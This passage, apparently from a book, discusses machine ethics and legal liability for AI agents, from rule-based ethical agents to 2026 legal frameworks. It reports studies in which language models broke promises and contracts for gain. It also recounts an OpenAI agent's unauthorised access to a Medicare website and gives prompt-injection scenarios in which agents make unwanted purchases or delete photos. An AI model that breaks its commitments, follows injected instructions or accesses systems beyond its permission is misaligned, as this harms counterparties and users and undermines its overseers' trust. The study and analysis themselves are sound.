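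Their agent has seven layers. The lowest reacts to immediate events. Above it are layers for logical reasoning, for beliefs, desires and intentions, and for rational choice. The next two deal with commitments to other agents and with the conventions of the agent's society. The top layer contains philosophical principles, which let the agent consider the long-term effects of its behaviour on everyone else. For a space mission, Rose and Huhns adapted Asimov's laws into seven principles, each of which gives way to those above it:

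1. Do not harm the mission, by action or inaction.
2. Do not harm the other participants.
3. Do not harm yourself.
4. Make rational progress toward the mission's goals.
5. Follow established conventions.
6. Make rational progress toward your own goals.
7. Operate efficiently.

Suppose the agent that runs a probe's camera has just enough battery power to survive the night, and the agent that runs the radio asks for some of it. If the mission will fail without the radio, the camera agent should give up the power and shut down, because the first principle outranks the third. If the power would only let the radio send its data sooner, the camera agent should keep it, because the third outranks the fourth.

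The ranking is easy to follow but leaves many questions unanswered. Rose and Huhns claim that agents obeying these principles would never get stuck waiting for one another, because that would violate the sixth. Yet if two agents each hold something the other needs, a duty to make progress does not determine which should let go first. The agents would need a convention, such as giving way to the more senior agent. The principles also do not define harm.

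Rose and Huhns acknowledge that the ethical theories they drew on explain how to justify a decision but not how to reach one. They add that these theories are written from the point of view of a single agent, and that an ethics designed explicitly for many agents would be worth studying.

### How Robin Hood decides

The French project ETHICAA worked on both problems. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) describes a procedure that an agent can use to choose its own actions and to judge those of other agents. The procedure separates a theory of the good, which covers moral values and rules, from a theory of the right, which determines what to do when these conflict with each other or with the agent's desires. For example, a starving orphan's theft of an apple may be bad under the first theory but acceptable under the second.

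The procedure has four steps, and Cointe and colleagues programmed an example in which the agent is Robin Hood.

**Awareness.** The agent describes its situation as beliefs and desires, which here are just stored statements. Robin believes that Paul is poor, Prince John is rich and Marian is unmarried. He desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich.

During evaluation, the agent works out which actions are possible and which it desires. Each action has conditions and consequences. For example, an agent can give only if it is not poor, and afterwards the recipient is rich and the giver is poor.

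**Goodness.** The agent checks actions against its values and moral rules. A value comes with a description of what supports it, such as

⟨⟨give(*α*), belief(poor(*α*))⟩, generosity⟩,

which means that giving to someone the agent believes to be poor supports generosity. One of Robin's rules is that generosity to the poor is moral. The program therefore classes giving to Paul as moral, and it classes taxing him as immoral.

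To judge rightness, the agent tests each action against several ethical principles, ranked in order of preference, and chooses an action that satisfies the highest-ranking principle any action can meet. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) explains the six principles in Robin's program. The first five exclude immoral actions.

| Rank | What the principle requires | Actions that satisfy it |
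|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible, desired and moral | None |
| 2 | Possible and moral, but not desired | Giving to Paul |
| 3 | Possible and desired | Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter, courting Marian |
| 4 | Possible and moral | Giving to Paul |
| 5 | Possible and not unwanted | All eleven actions in the results, including waiting |
| 6 | Possible and desired, even if immoral | Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter, courting Marian |

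No action meets the first principle, because Robin does not desire the one moral action available. Only giving to Paul meets the second, so he does that. If he ranked the third principle above the second, he would steal or go courting instead.

An agent's moral judgement depends largely on how the designer defines each value. Cointe and colleagues suggest that honesty could mean not saying anything that contradicts one's beliefs, or it could mean telling people what one believes when they believe something else. John's agent may keep quiet about his $450 limit under the first definition, but under the second it would have to correct a shop that thought he could pay only $400.

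### Judging another agent

People analysed the ethics of Clippy from outside, but Robin's program can judge another program using that program's beliefs. In the example, Little John gives to Peter. Robin first makes a "blind" judgement, using only his own beliefs and principles. He believes that Peter is rich, so giving to Peter is not the right action, and he judges Little John unethical. He then repeats the judgement with Little John's beliefs, which are that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and judges Little John ethical.

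An agent can also use another's moral rules, for example to judge a doctor by the medical profession's code. If it knows all the other agent's beliefs, desires, rules and principles, it can rerun the other's whole decision. This could settle some disputes between honest agents. In the camera sale where John's payment left at 11:59 and arrived at 12:01, his agent might first conclude that the shop had broken its promise. If it then used the shop's belief that the payment was late, it would conclude that the shop had acted in good faith, and the two agents could discuss whose clock to use.

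Blind judgement is very strict because any action other than the best one fails. Robin would have called Little John unethical for sitting still. Cointe and colleagues recognised that their model has no degrees of rightness and hoped to add them. A more serious problem is that a dishonest agent can lie about its beliefs. If Peter had bribed him, Little John could still say he had thought Peter was poor. The model does not cover how agents learn each other's beliefs.

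### Conduct learned from training

Cointe and colleagues considered letting agents learn ethics from examples that experts had judged, but saw two drawbacks. Nobody could guarantee how the agent would behave, because it might learn too little from the examples or copy them too closely. It would also decide by comparing new cases with past ones instead of by deduction, so other agents would struggle to understand its ethics.

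Language-model agents learn in roughly this way, on a much larger scale. A model first learns to predict text, including much about right and wrong. Its developer then trains it further, often by having people compare its answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Developers also use written principles. In one method, context distillation, they give the model instructions, record its responses, and train it to respond the same way without the instructions.

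Such a model does not fit neatly into Moor's categories. Like an explicit ethical agent, it can generate long discussions of honesty, but nobody can find where it looks up and applies a principle, whereas that step can be found in Robin's program. Its output about promises is therefore weak evidence of whether it will keep one.

### Will it do the right thing at a cost?

In the group experiments on cheating, agents often copied a teammate's cheat once the system had accepted it. Language-model agents also abandon moral commitments without a bad example to follow, if keeping them lowers their payoff. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in repeated games where the moral choice earned less.

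In one game, the model plays the head of an AI company competing with a rival for customers. Each month, both companies choose whether to train their products on data that violates users' privacy. If there are 100 new customers and both companies respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, that company gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, a scandal reduces the total to 60, or 30 each. So violating privacy brings in more customers that month whatever the rival does, but both companies do better if neither violates it than if both do.

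Other versions involved a contract to report earnings truthfully or a choice between clean and polluting production, and a neutral version had no moral content. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in some runs a company that earned too little went out of business. The table gives results for five of the nine models. A payoff of 100 per cent means the model earned as much as it could in every round.

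| Model | Cooperation, neutral version | Cooperation, moral versions | Payoff, moral versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 32.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 91.5% |

All nine models cooperated more when the choice had a moral side, so they were responding to more than the payoffs, but none did so consistently. Floridi and Sanders count an agent as evil after one bad act. That standard would make all nine models evil and hide the large differences between them. Good conduct also reduced earnings. When its survival was at stake, GPT-4o always earned enough to stay in business in the neutral version, but only 54 per cent of the time in the moral versions.

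The scores probably make some models look worse than they are. Backmann and colleagues counted every refusal to cooperate as a moral failure, even when the partner had been cheating from the start. Many people would think that an agent has less of a duty to share with a partner that constantly lies about its earnings. But that excuse does not work in the privacy game, because the victims are the users, not the rival company.

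Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether models stick to what they have announced. In their games, every player publicly announces a choice and then privately makes one. They measured the temptation to break a promise as

*Γ* = *x* − *u*,

where *u* is what a player earns if everyone keeps their word and *x* is the most it could earn by changing only its own choice.

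Suppose four players have five tokens each, and tokens put into a common pot are doubled and shared equally. All four say they will put in everything, which would give them 10 each. If one player keeps its tokens, it ends up with 12.5, so *Γ* is 2.5, and the other three get 7.5 each. Shi and colleagues call this a selfish lie. They call a lie "win-win" if it benefits the liar without hurting the group, as when two players have volunteered for a job that needs only one, and one of them then drops out.

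Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios across six games. Most of these departures served the model's own interest. A second model reviewed the reasoning behind 20,428 of them. For most of the nine models, that reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise.

However, the researchers had written the announcements and assigned them to the models, so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model which abandons an assigned promise would probably abandon its own. This does not clearly follow, since people who keep their word may not feel bound by a promise that somebody else made for them. The fact that the promises were assigned may also explain why the models so rarely mentioned them.

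Contracts are a fairer test, and newer models break those too. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers and suppliers. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol made more profit than a cooperative reference program by breaking contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42 per cent of games. Models went on breaking contracts even when the chance of being able to comply rose from 55 to 95 per cent, so difficulty alone does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6 per cent of customers' breaches and 55.6 per cent of suppliers' as deliberate.

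The same models responded in kind to a partner's breach in at least 89.5 per cent of the relevant games. Such an agent might please its owner, since it makes money and is hard to cheat, but John, on the other side of the contract, would have less reason to be pleased.

An agent can also make a bad promise when it has nothing to gain. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent has no means of keeping. John's agent might say that it will check the price again tomorrow, although it has no way to start itself up then. Such a promise is defective from the moment the agent makes it, even without any temptation. An explicit design has an advantage here. Robin's program checks what is possible before it considers what is right, and a designer could allow it to make only promises it is able to keep.

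### Written rules or trained judgement?

The main benefit of explicit rules is that people can find mistakes in them. Cointe and colleagues apply their procedure to an old puzzle in which a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding. The person who answers can tell the truth, lie or refuse to say. The program recommends refusing, which satisfies all three of its principles.

But its table of results also lists telling the truth as satisfying the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine allows a harmful side effect only if, among other things, the reason for it is serious enough, and avoiding trouble with a murderer hardly seems serious enough to justify giving away his victim. A reader can spot this doubtful entry, trace it to how the principle was coded, and correct it. There is no comparable way to correct whatever led a language model to break its contract in 42 per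 cent of games.

The rules are brittle, however. Cointe and colleagues entered Robin's beliefs by hand. If they had left out the fact that Paul is poor, no action would have met either of the top two principles, and the program would have rated stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian as equally right. On the open web, someone would have to supply such facts for every shop and button. A language model can read a page about Paul and work out that he is poor without anyone entering that fact beforehand.

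An agent could combine the two, with a language model supplying the beliefs and ordinary code applying the rules. The final step would then be easy to inspect, but the result would be only as good as the beliefs. If a prompt injection added the false belief that Peter is penniless, the code would give him Robin's money even though it applied the rules correctly. The combination is safest for rules that depend on facts ordinary software can check, such as the price of a purchase or whether the owner has approved it. A rule against misleading sales messages would still depend on the model's trained judgement, which developers can only test on samples.

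Neither approach gives John's agent a good way to tell whether it can trust the shop's agent. A shop could publish its agent's rules, but John would not know whether the program he is dealing with follows them. If the shop's agent uses a language model, the shop could name the model, and John could look up how often it breaks contracts in tests. That would be useful, but the shop's private instructions may make the model behave differently, and the shop can replace the model at any time. Even a complete copy of the model would not help much, because nobody can yet read its values from the numbers inside it. The fully informed judgement that Cointe and colleagues describe is therefore not possible between strangers. For a $400 camera, John's agent would do better to withhold payment until the camera arrives.

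## Who answers when an agent does harm, and what public frameworks apply?

Suppose John's agent pays the shop $400 in advance for a new camera, and the one that arrives is refurbished and worth $250. The shop's page had "new" in its heading and "refurbished" in small grey type at the bottom, and the agent relied on the heading. John could try to recover the $150 he lost from the shop, the vendor that runs his agent, or the developer of its language model if that is a different company. Otherwise he bears the loss.

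His strongest claim is against the shop. In most legal systems, a buyer can cancel a contract or claim damages if the seller's false statement led him to agree to it, and consumer law usually adds further rights. It should make little difference that a program read the page. But he may recover nothing if the shop is abroad or has closed.

John has to rely on consumer law and his contract to claim against the vendor, and the contract may cap what the vendor has to pay. He would also have to show that the agent fell below a reasonable standard, for instance by showing that competing agents read the small print. If a separate company developed the model, John has no contract with it, and courts are usually reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss without one.

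John may also be partly to blame. If he asked for "the cheapest one" and never said it had to be new, the agent did what he told it to. Deciding this requires his instructions, the page as the agent received it, and a record of what the agent did next. Brazier and colleagues suggested in 2003 that agents might have to keep such a record to help determine users' liability. Today the vendor usually holds it, which is a problem if the vendor is at fault.

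### Is John bound by what his agent buys?

Lawyers used to wonder whether two programs could make a contract, since a contract requires agreement and perhaps no one on either side knows about the deal. Every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

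Section 14 of the Act, which appears in Minnesota's statutes as the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions*, has three rules:

- Two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms.
- An electronic agent and a person can also form one, for example when the person clicks a button knowing that this will complete the sale.
- Ordinary law determines the terms.

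So John has a contract with the shop even if he was asleep when his agent placed the order. Ordinary contract law determines whether the shop promised a new camera and what he can do about it.

Another section of the Act protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with a program and gets no chance to correct it. John may be able to cancel if he types 10 instead of 1, but this protection does not apply if his agent orders ten cameras, because the individual did not make the error. The Act's official comments assume that programs stay within preset instructions, but they allow for the possibility that agents might one day act autonomously and leave it to courts to adapt.

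The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, or UNCITRAL (2025), deals with autonomous systems more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and later published with a guide. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Like section 14, it keeps a contract valid even when no human reviewed it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system to perform it, even if the result was unexpected.

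That person is not always obvious, since a vendor may operate the system. The guide suggests looking at who deployed it, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what is usual in the trade. For the camera, most of these factors point to John. But the rule settles only whose order it was. It does not decide who finally pays or affect any claim John has against the vendor.

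Countries can add an optional article on unexpected actions. It prevents the shop from relying on an order if John could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that he did not. In practice, it would probably work like this:

| What John's agent does | Could John have expected it? | Should the shop have known? | Can the shop rely on the order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $440 when another shop charges $400 | Yes | – | Yes |
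| Orders 40 cameras after a prompt injection in a review | No | Yes, because consumers rarely buy 40 | No |
| Orders one unwanted lens after the same injection | No | No | Yes |
| Buys the refurbished camera because of the heading | Probably not | Yes, because the shop wrote the page | Probably not |

The unwanted lens is the hard case, because neither John nor the shop did anything wrong. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that whoever uses an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. This seems fair to the shop, which cannot see John's instructions, but it makes his claim against the vendor more important.

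It can be hard to say what a party "knew" when programs made the deal. In 2017, a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a program belonging to the firm B2C2 to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. Because the program was deterministic, the court looked mainly at what its programmer had known and believed. He had set the extreme price as a fallback, without meaning to exploit anyone's mistake.

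When a language-model agent sets a price, there may be no programmer who chose it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but decided to leave the matter to judges.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show enough intention to support a contractual promise. On this view, an owner who tells an agent only to make $1 million has not agreed to each deal it makes. But the seller never saw those instructions, and if their vagueness could undo a sale, owners could back out of only the bad deals. UNCITRAL's exception is better because it depends on what the seller could have known.

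Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) gives more protection to whoever deals with an agent. A business that uses an agent is bound whether or not it reviewed the terms, but the other side is bound only if a person representing it could have reviewed them beforehand. This suits a customer buying from an automated shop, but it is less clear what "could have reviewed" means when the customer sends an agent to avoid reading the terms.

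Lawyers are also drafting contract terms that businesses could adopt without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet approved. In 2025, the institute adopted separate model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers.

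### When the victim is outside the contract

Contract law offers little help to people who never dealt with the agent or its owner. Suppose a prompt injection makes John's agent delete Maria's holiday photos from their shared album. She can sue for negligence, but she must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. John may have been careless in giving a shopping agent access to the album. The vendor may have released an agent it knew would follow strangers' instructions. Maria would have to prove what a careful vendor would have done, and there is little settled practice to compare with.

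Someone harmed by an agent can at least expect an answer from a person or a company. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

Under product liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, only that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

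Maria could claim for the lost photos under the new directive, which covers the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. She could claim against the agent's manufacturer, and against the model developer if the model was a defective component. The fact that a stranger wrote the prompt injection would not reduce their liability to her. If technical complexity made the defect too hard to prove, a court could presume it if she showed that a defect was likely.

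The directive would not help John recover his $150, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It also would not help a company whose sales records the agent deleted. Both would need to claim in contract or negligence, and each EU country has its own rules for such claims. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have not agreed on when software is a product.

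### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

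Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give most of the dates, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. The times are Australian.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the website |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
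| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

The government heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it, then at least 29 more to tell the government. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

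OpenAI had also sent its message to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese called the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. The government also needed to explain why its own systems had not detected the breach and why its staff took a day and a half to find the email.

Australia may introduce a reporting duty like its existing rule that firms must disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). If a 72-hour limit had run from when OpenAI recorded the breach, the email would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it was sent. But OpenAI would not have noticed the breach any sooner, because it found it only in a retrospective review begun after other incidents in July. To be useful,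 a reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty as well, since otherwise a company that looks less carefully has less to report.

OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone and would welcome a legal duty, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Responsibility is easy to assign here because OpenAI developed the model, ran the agent and set the task, making it owner, vendor and developer at once. Nobody has faced charges, and the federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Hacking offences generally require a person to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised, which is difficult to show when an agent chose the step. But *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach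 ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who thinks governments should consider enforcing existing hacking laws before writing new ones.

The breach helped change Australian policy. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* describes how the country's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped earlier proposals for mandatory rules on high-risk AI and gave the new AI Safety Institute only an advisory role. The government had already turned back towards legislation in July 2026, before it knew about the breach. After the breach it set up a taskforce, and in November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of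 their models. The government expects to introduce the bill in 2027.

One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. This would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct, if the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the breach, but they would have to prove what reasonable steps were, which is much the same difficulty Maria faces in a negligence claim.

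### What public frameworks ask of agents

Governments and standards bodies have begun to describe such steps. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for organisations that deploy agentic AI. In February, the US standards institute NIST launched an initiative on agent standards and asked for comments on a paper about how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. The EU's AI Act covers agents under its general definition of an AI system, not as a separate category, and its requirements depend largely on what an agent is used for.

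| | Singapore's framework | NIST's initiative and paper | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Give each agent an identity linked to a responsible person, team or other agent | Explores how to identify agents, partly with existing login standards | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| Limits on authority | Allow only the tools and data the task needs | Explores how an owner can delegate limited rights | High-risk systems need risk management |
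| Records | Log and monitor agents' actions | Explores logs that tie each action to whoever authorised it | High-risk systems must log events automatically |
| Human approval | Require it at important points, such as before irreversible actions | Asks how to link an agent's identity to the human who approves | People must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems |
| Dealings between agents | Test agents together as well as separately | Supports common protocols | No specific rule |
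| Binding? | No | No | Yes, but the EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027 |

John's shopping agent would not normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, unlike an agent that screens job applicants. The main duty in the table that applies to it is disclosure, which has been in force since August 2026. If the agent writes to a shop assistant, its provider must make sure the assistant knows they are dealing with a program. The duty protects only people, so it does not apply to messages sent to the shop's own agent. The detailed advice on permissions and approval would help John more, but it is voluntary.

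A court deciding whether a vendor took reasonable care may consider what respected bodies recommended at the time, even if their advice was voluntary. If John's agent bought something expensive that he could not return, without asking him, he could point out that Singapore's framework advises human approval before irreversible actions. The vendor could reply that the framework is foreign and written for organisations, not shoppers. NIST's February paper would help John less, since it consists mostly of questions.

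The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission. It defines a serious incident by harms such as death, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a breach that exposed only statistics and file names, like the one in Australia, might not count.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a vendor follows any of this advice. For the *2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues examined public information about 30 widely used agents. They found no published results from the vendor's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Vendors had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. A vendor may run tests without publishing them, so these figures do not show that the other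 agents are unsafe. But without published results, John cannot compare agents' safety before choosing one, which weakens the case for making him answer for the choice.

### Should the owner, the vendor or the agent pay?

The simplest rule is to make owners pay for the harm their agents do. The owner chooses the agent, instructs it and benefits from its work, and is usually the person others can find. If owners escaped liability, they would have less reason to set a spending limit or check an order. The objection is that an owner like John cannot inspect a language model or foresee that a grey line of text will make it fail, so he would be paying for mistakes that only the vendor can correct.

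Vendors can prevent such mistakes and spread the cost of the rest. Suppose an agent makes one bad purchase in every 1,000 orders, and each bad purchase costs its owner $150. The average loss is then 15 cents an order. An extra check that costs the vendor 5 cents an order would prevent half of these losses, saving owners 7.5 cents an order. A vendor that has to compensate owners would gain 2.5 cents an order by adding the check, while a vendor that bears none of the loss would lose 5 cents an order unless owners noticed the improvement and rewarded it.

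There are good reasons not to make vendors pay for every loss. They do not control what owners ask for, and owners who know they will get their money back may become careless. Vendors might also limit agents to very safe tasks or charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones. But these reasons do not justify leaving John with losses from a defect in the agent, because the vendor could still refuse to compensate him for losses caused by his own instructions.

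Legal personality would make the agent itself answerable, as a company is. It could then sign contracts in its own name and pay damages from its own funds or insurance. Supporters see this as a way to deal with harm that no human intended or could have foreseen, where a negligence claim might fail against everyone.

An agent has only the money someone gives it. If an owner puts $500 in its account and it causes $20,000 of damage, the victim is left $19,500 short while the owner keeps the profits from earlier deals. Companies can create the same problem, but they have directors whom a court can question or disqualify. If the aim is to compensate victims, a law could require owners or vendors to carry insurance without making the agent a person.

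Air Canada made a similar argument in a small case in 2024. Its website's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

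UNCITRAL also treats automated systems as tools with no legal personality. In its guide, it avoids saying that they make "decisions", because the word might suggest that they have a will of their own. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to give agents legal duties without rights avoids some of the objections to legal personality, but it does not identify a source of money for compensation, so a person or company would still have to pay.

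For ordinary purchases, the fairest arrangement is probably to hold John to his agent's contracts with honest sellers, and to make the vendor compensate him when a defect in the agent caused the loss. A seller that misled the agent should not be able to enforce the sale. A lawsuit over a $150 loss would cost more than it could recover, so John needs a cheaper remedy, such as a refund scheme run by the vendor or the payment company. He also needs access to the agent's log to show what went wrong.
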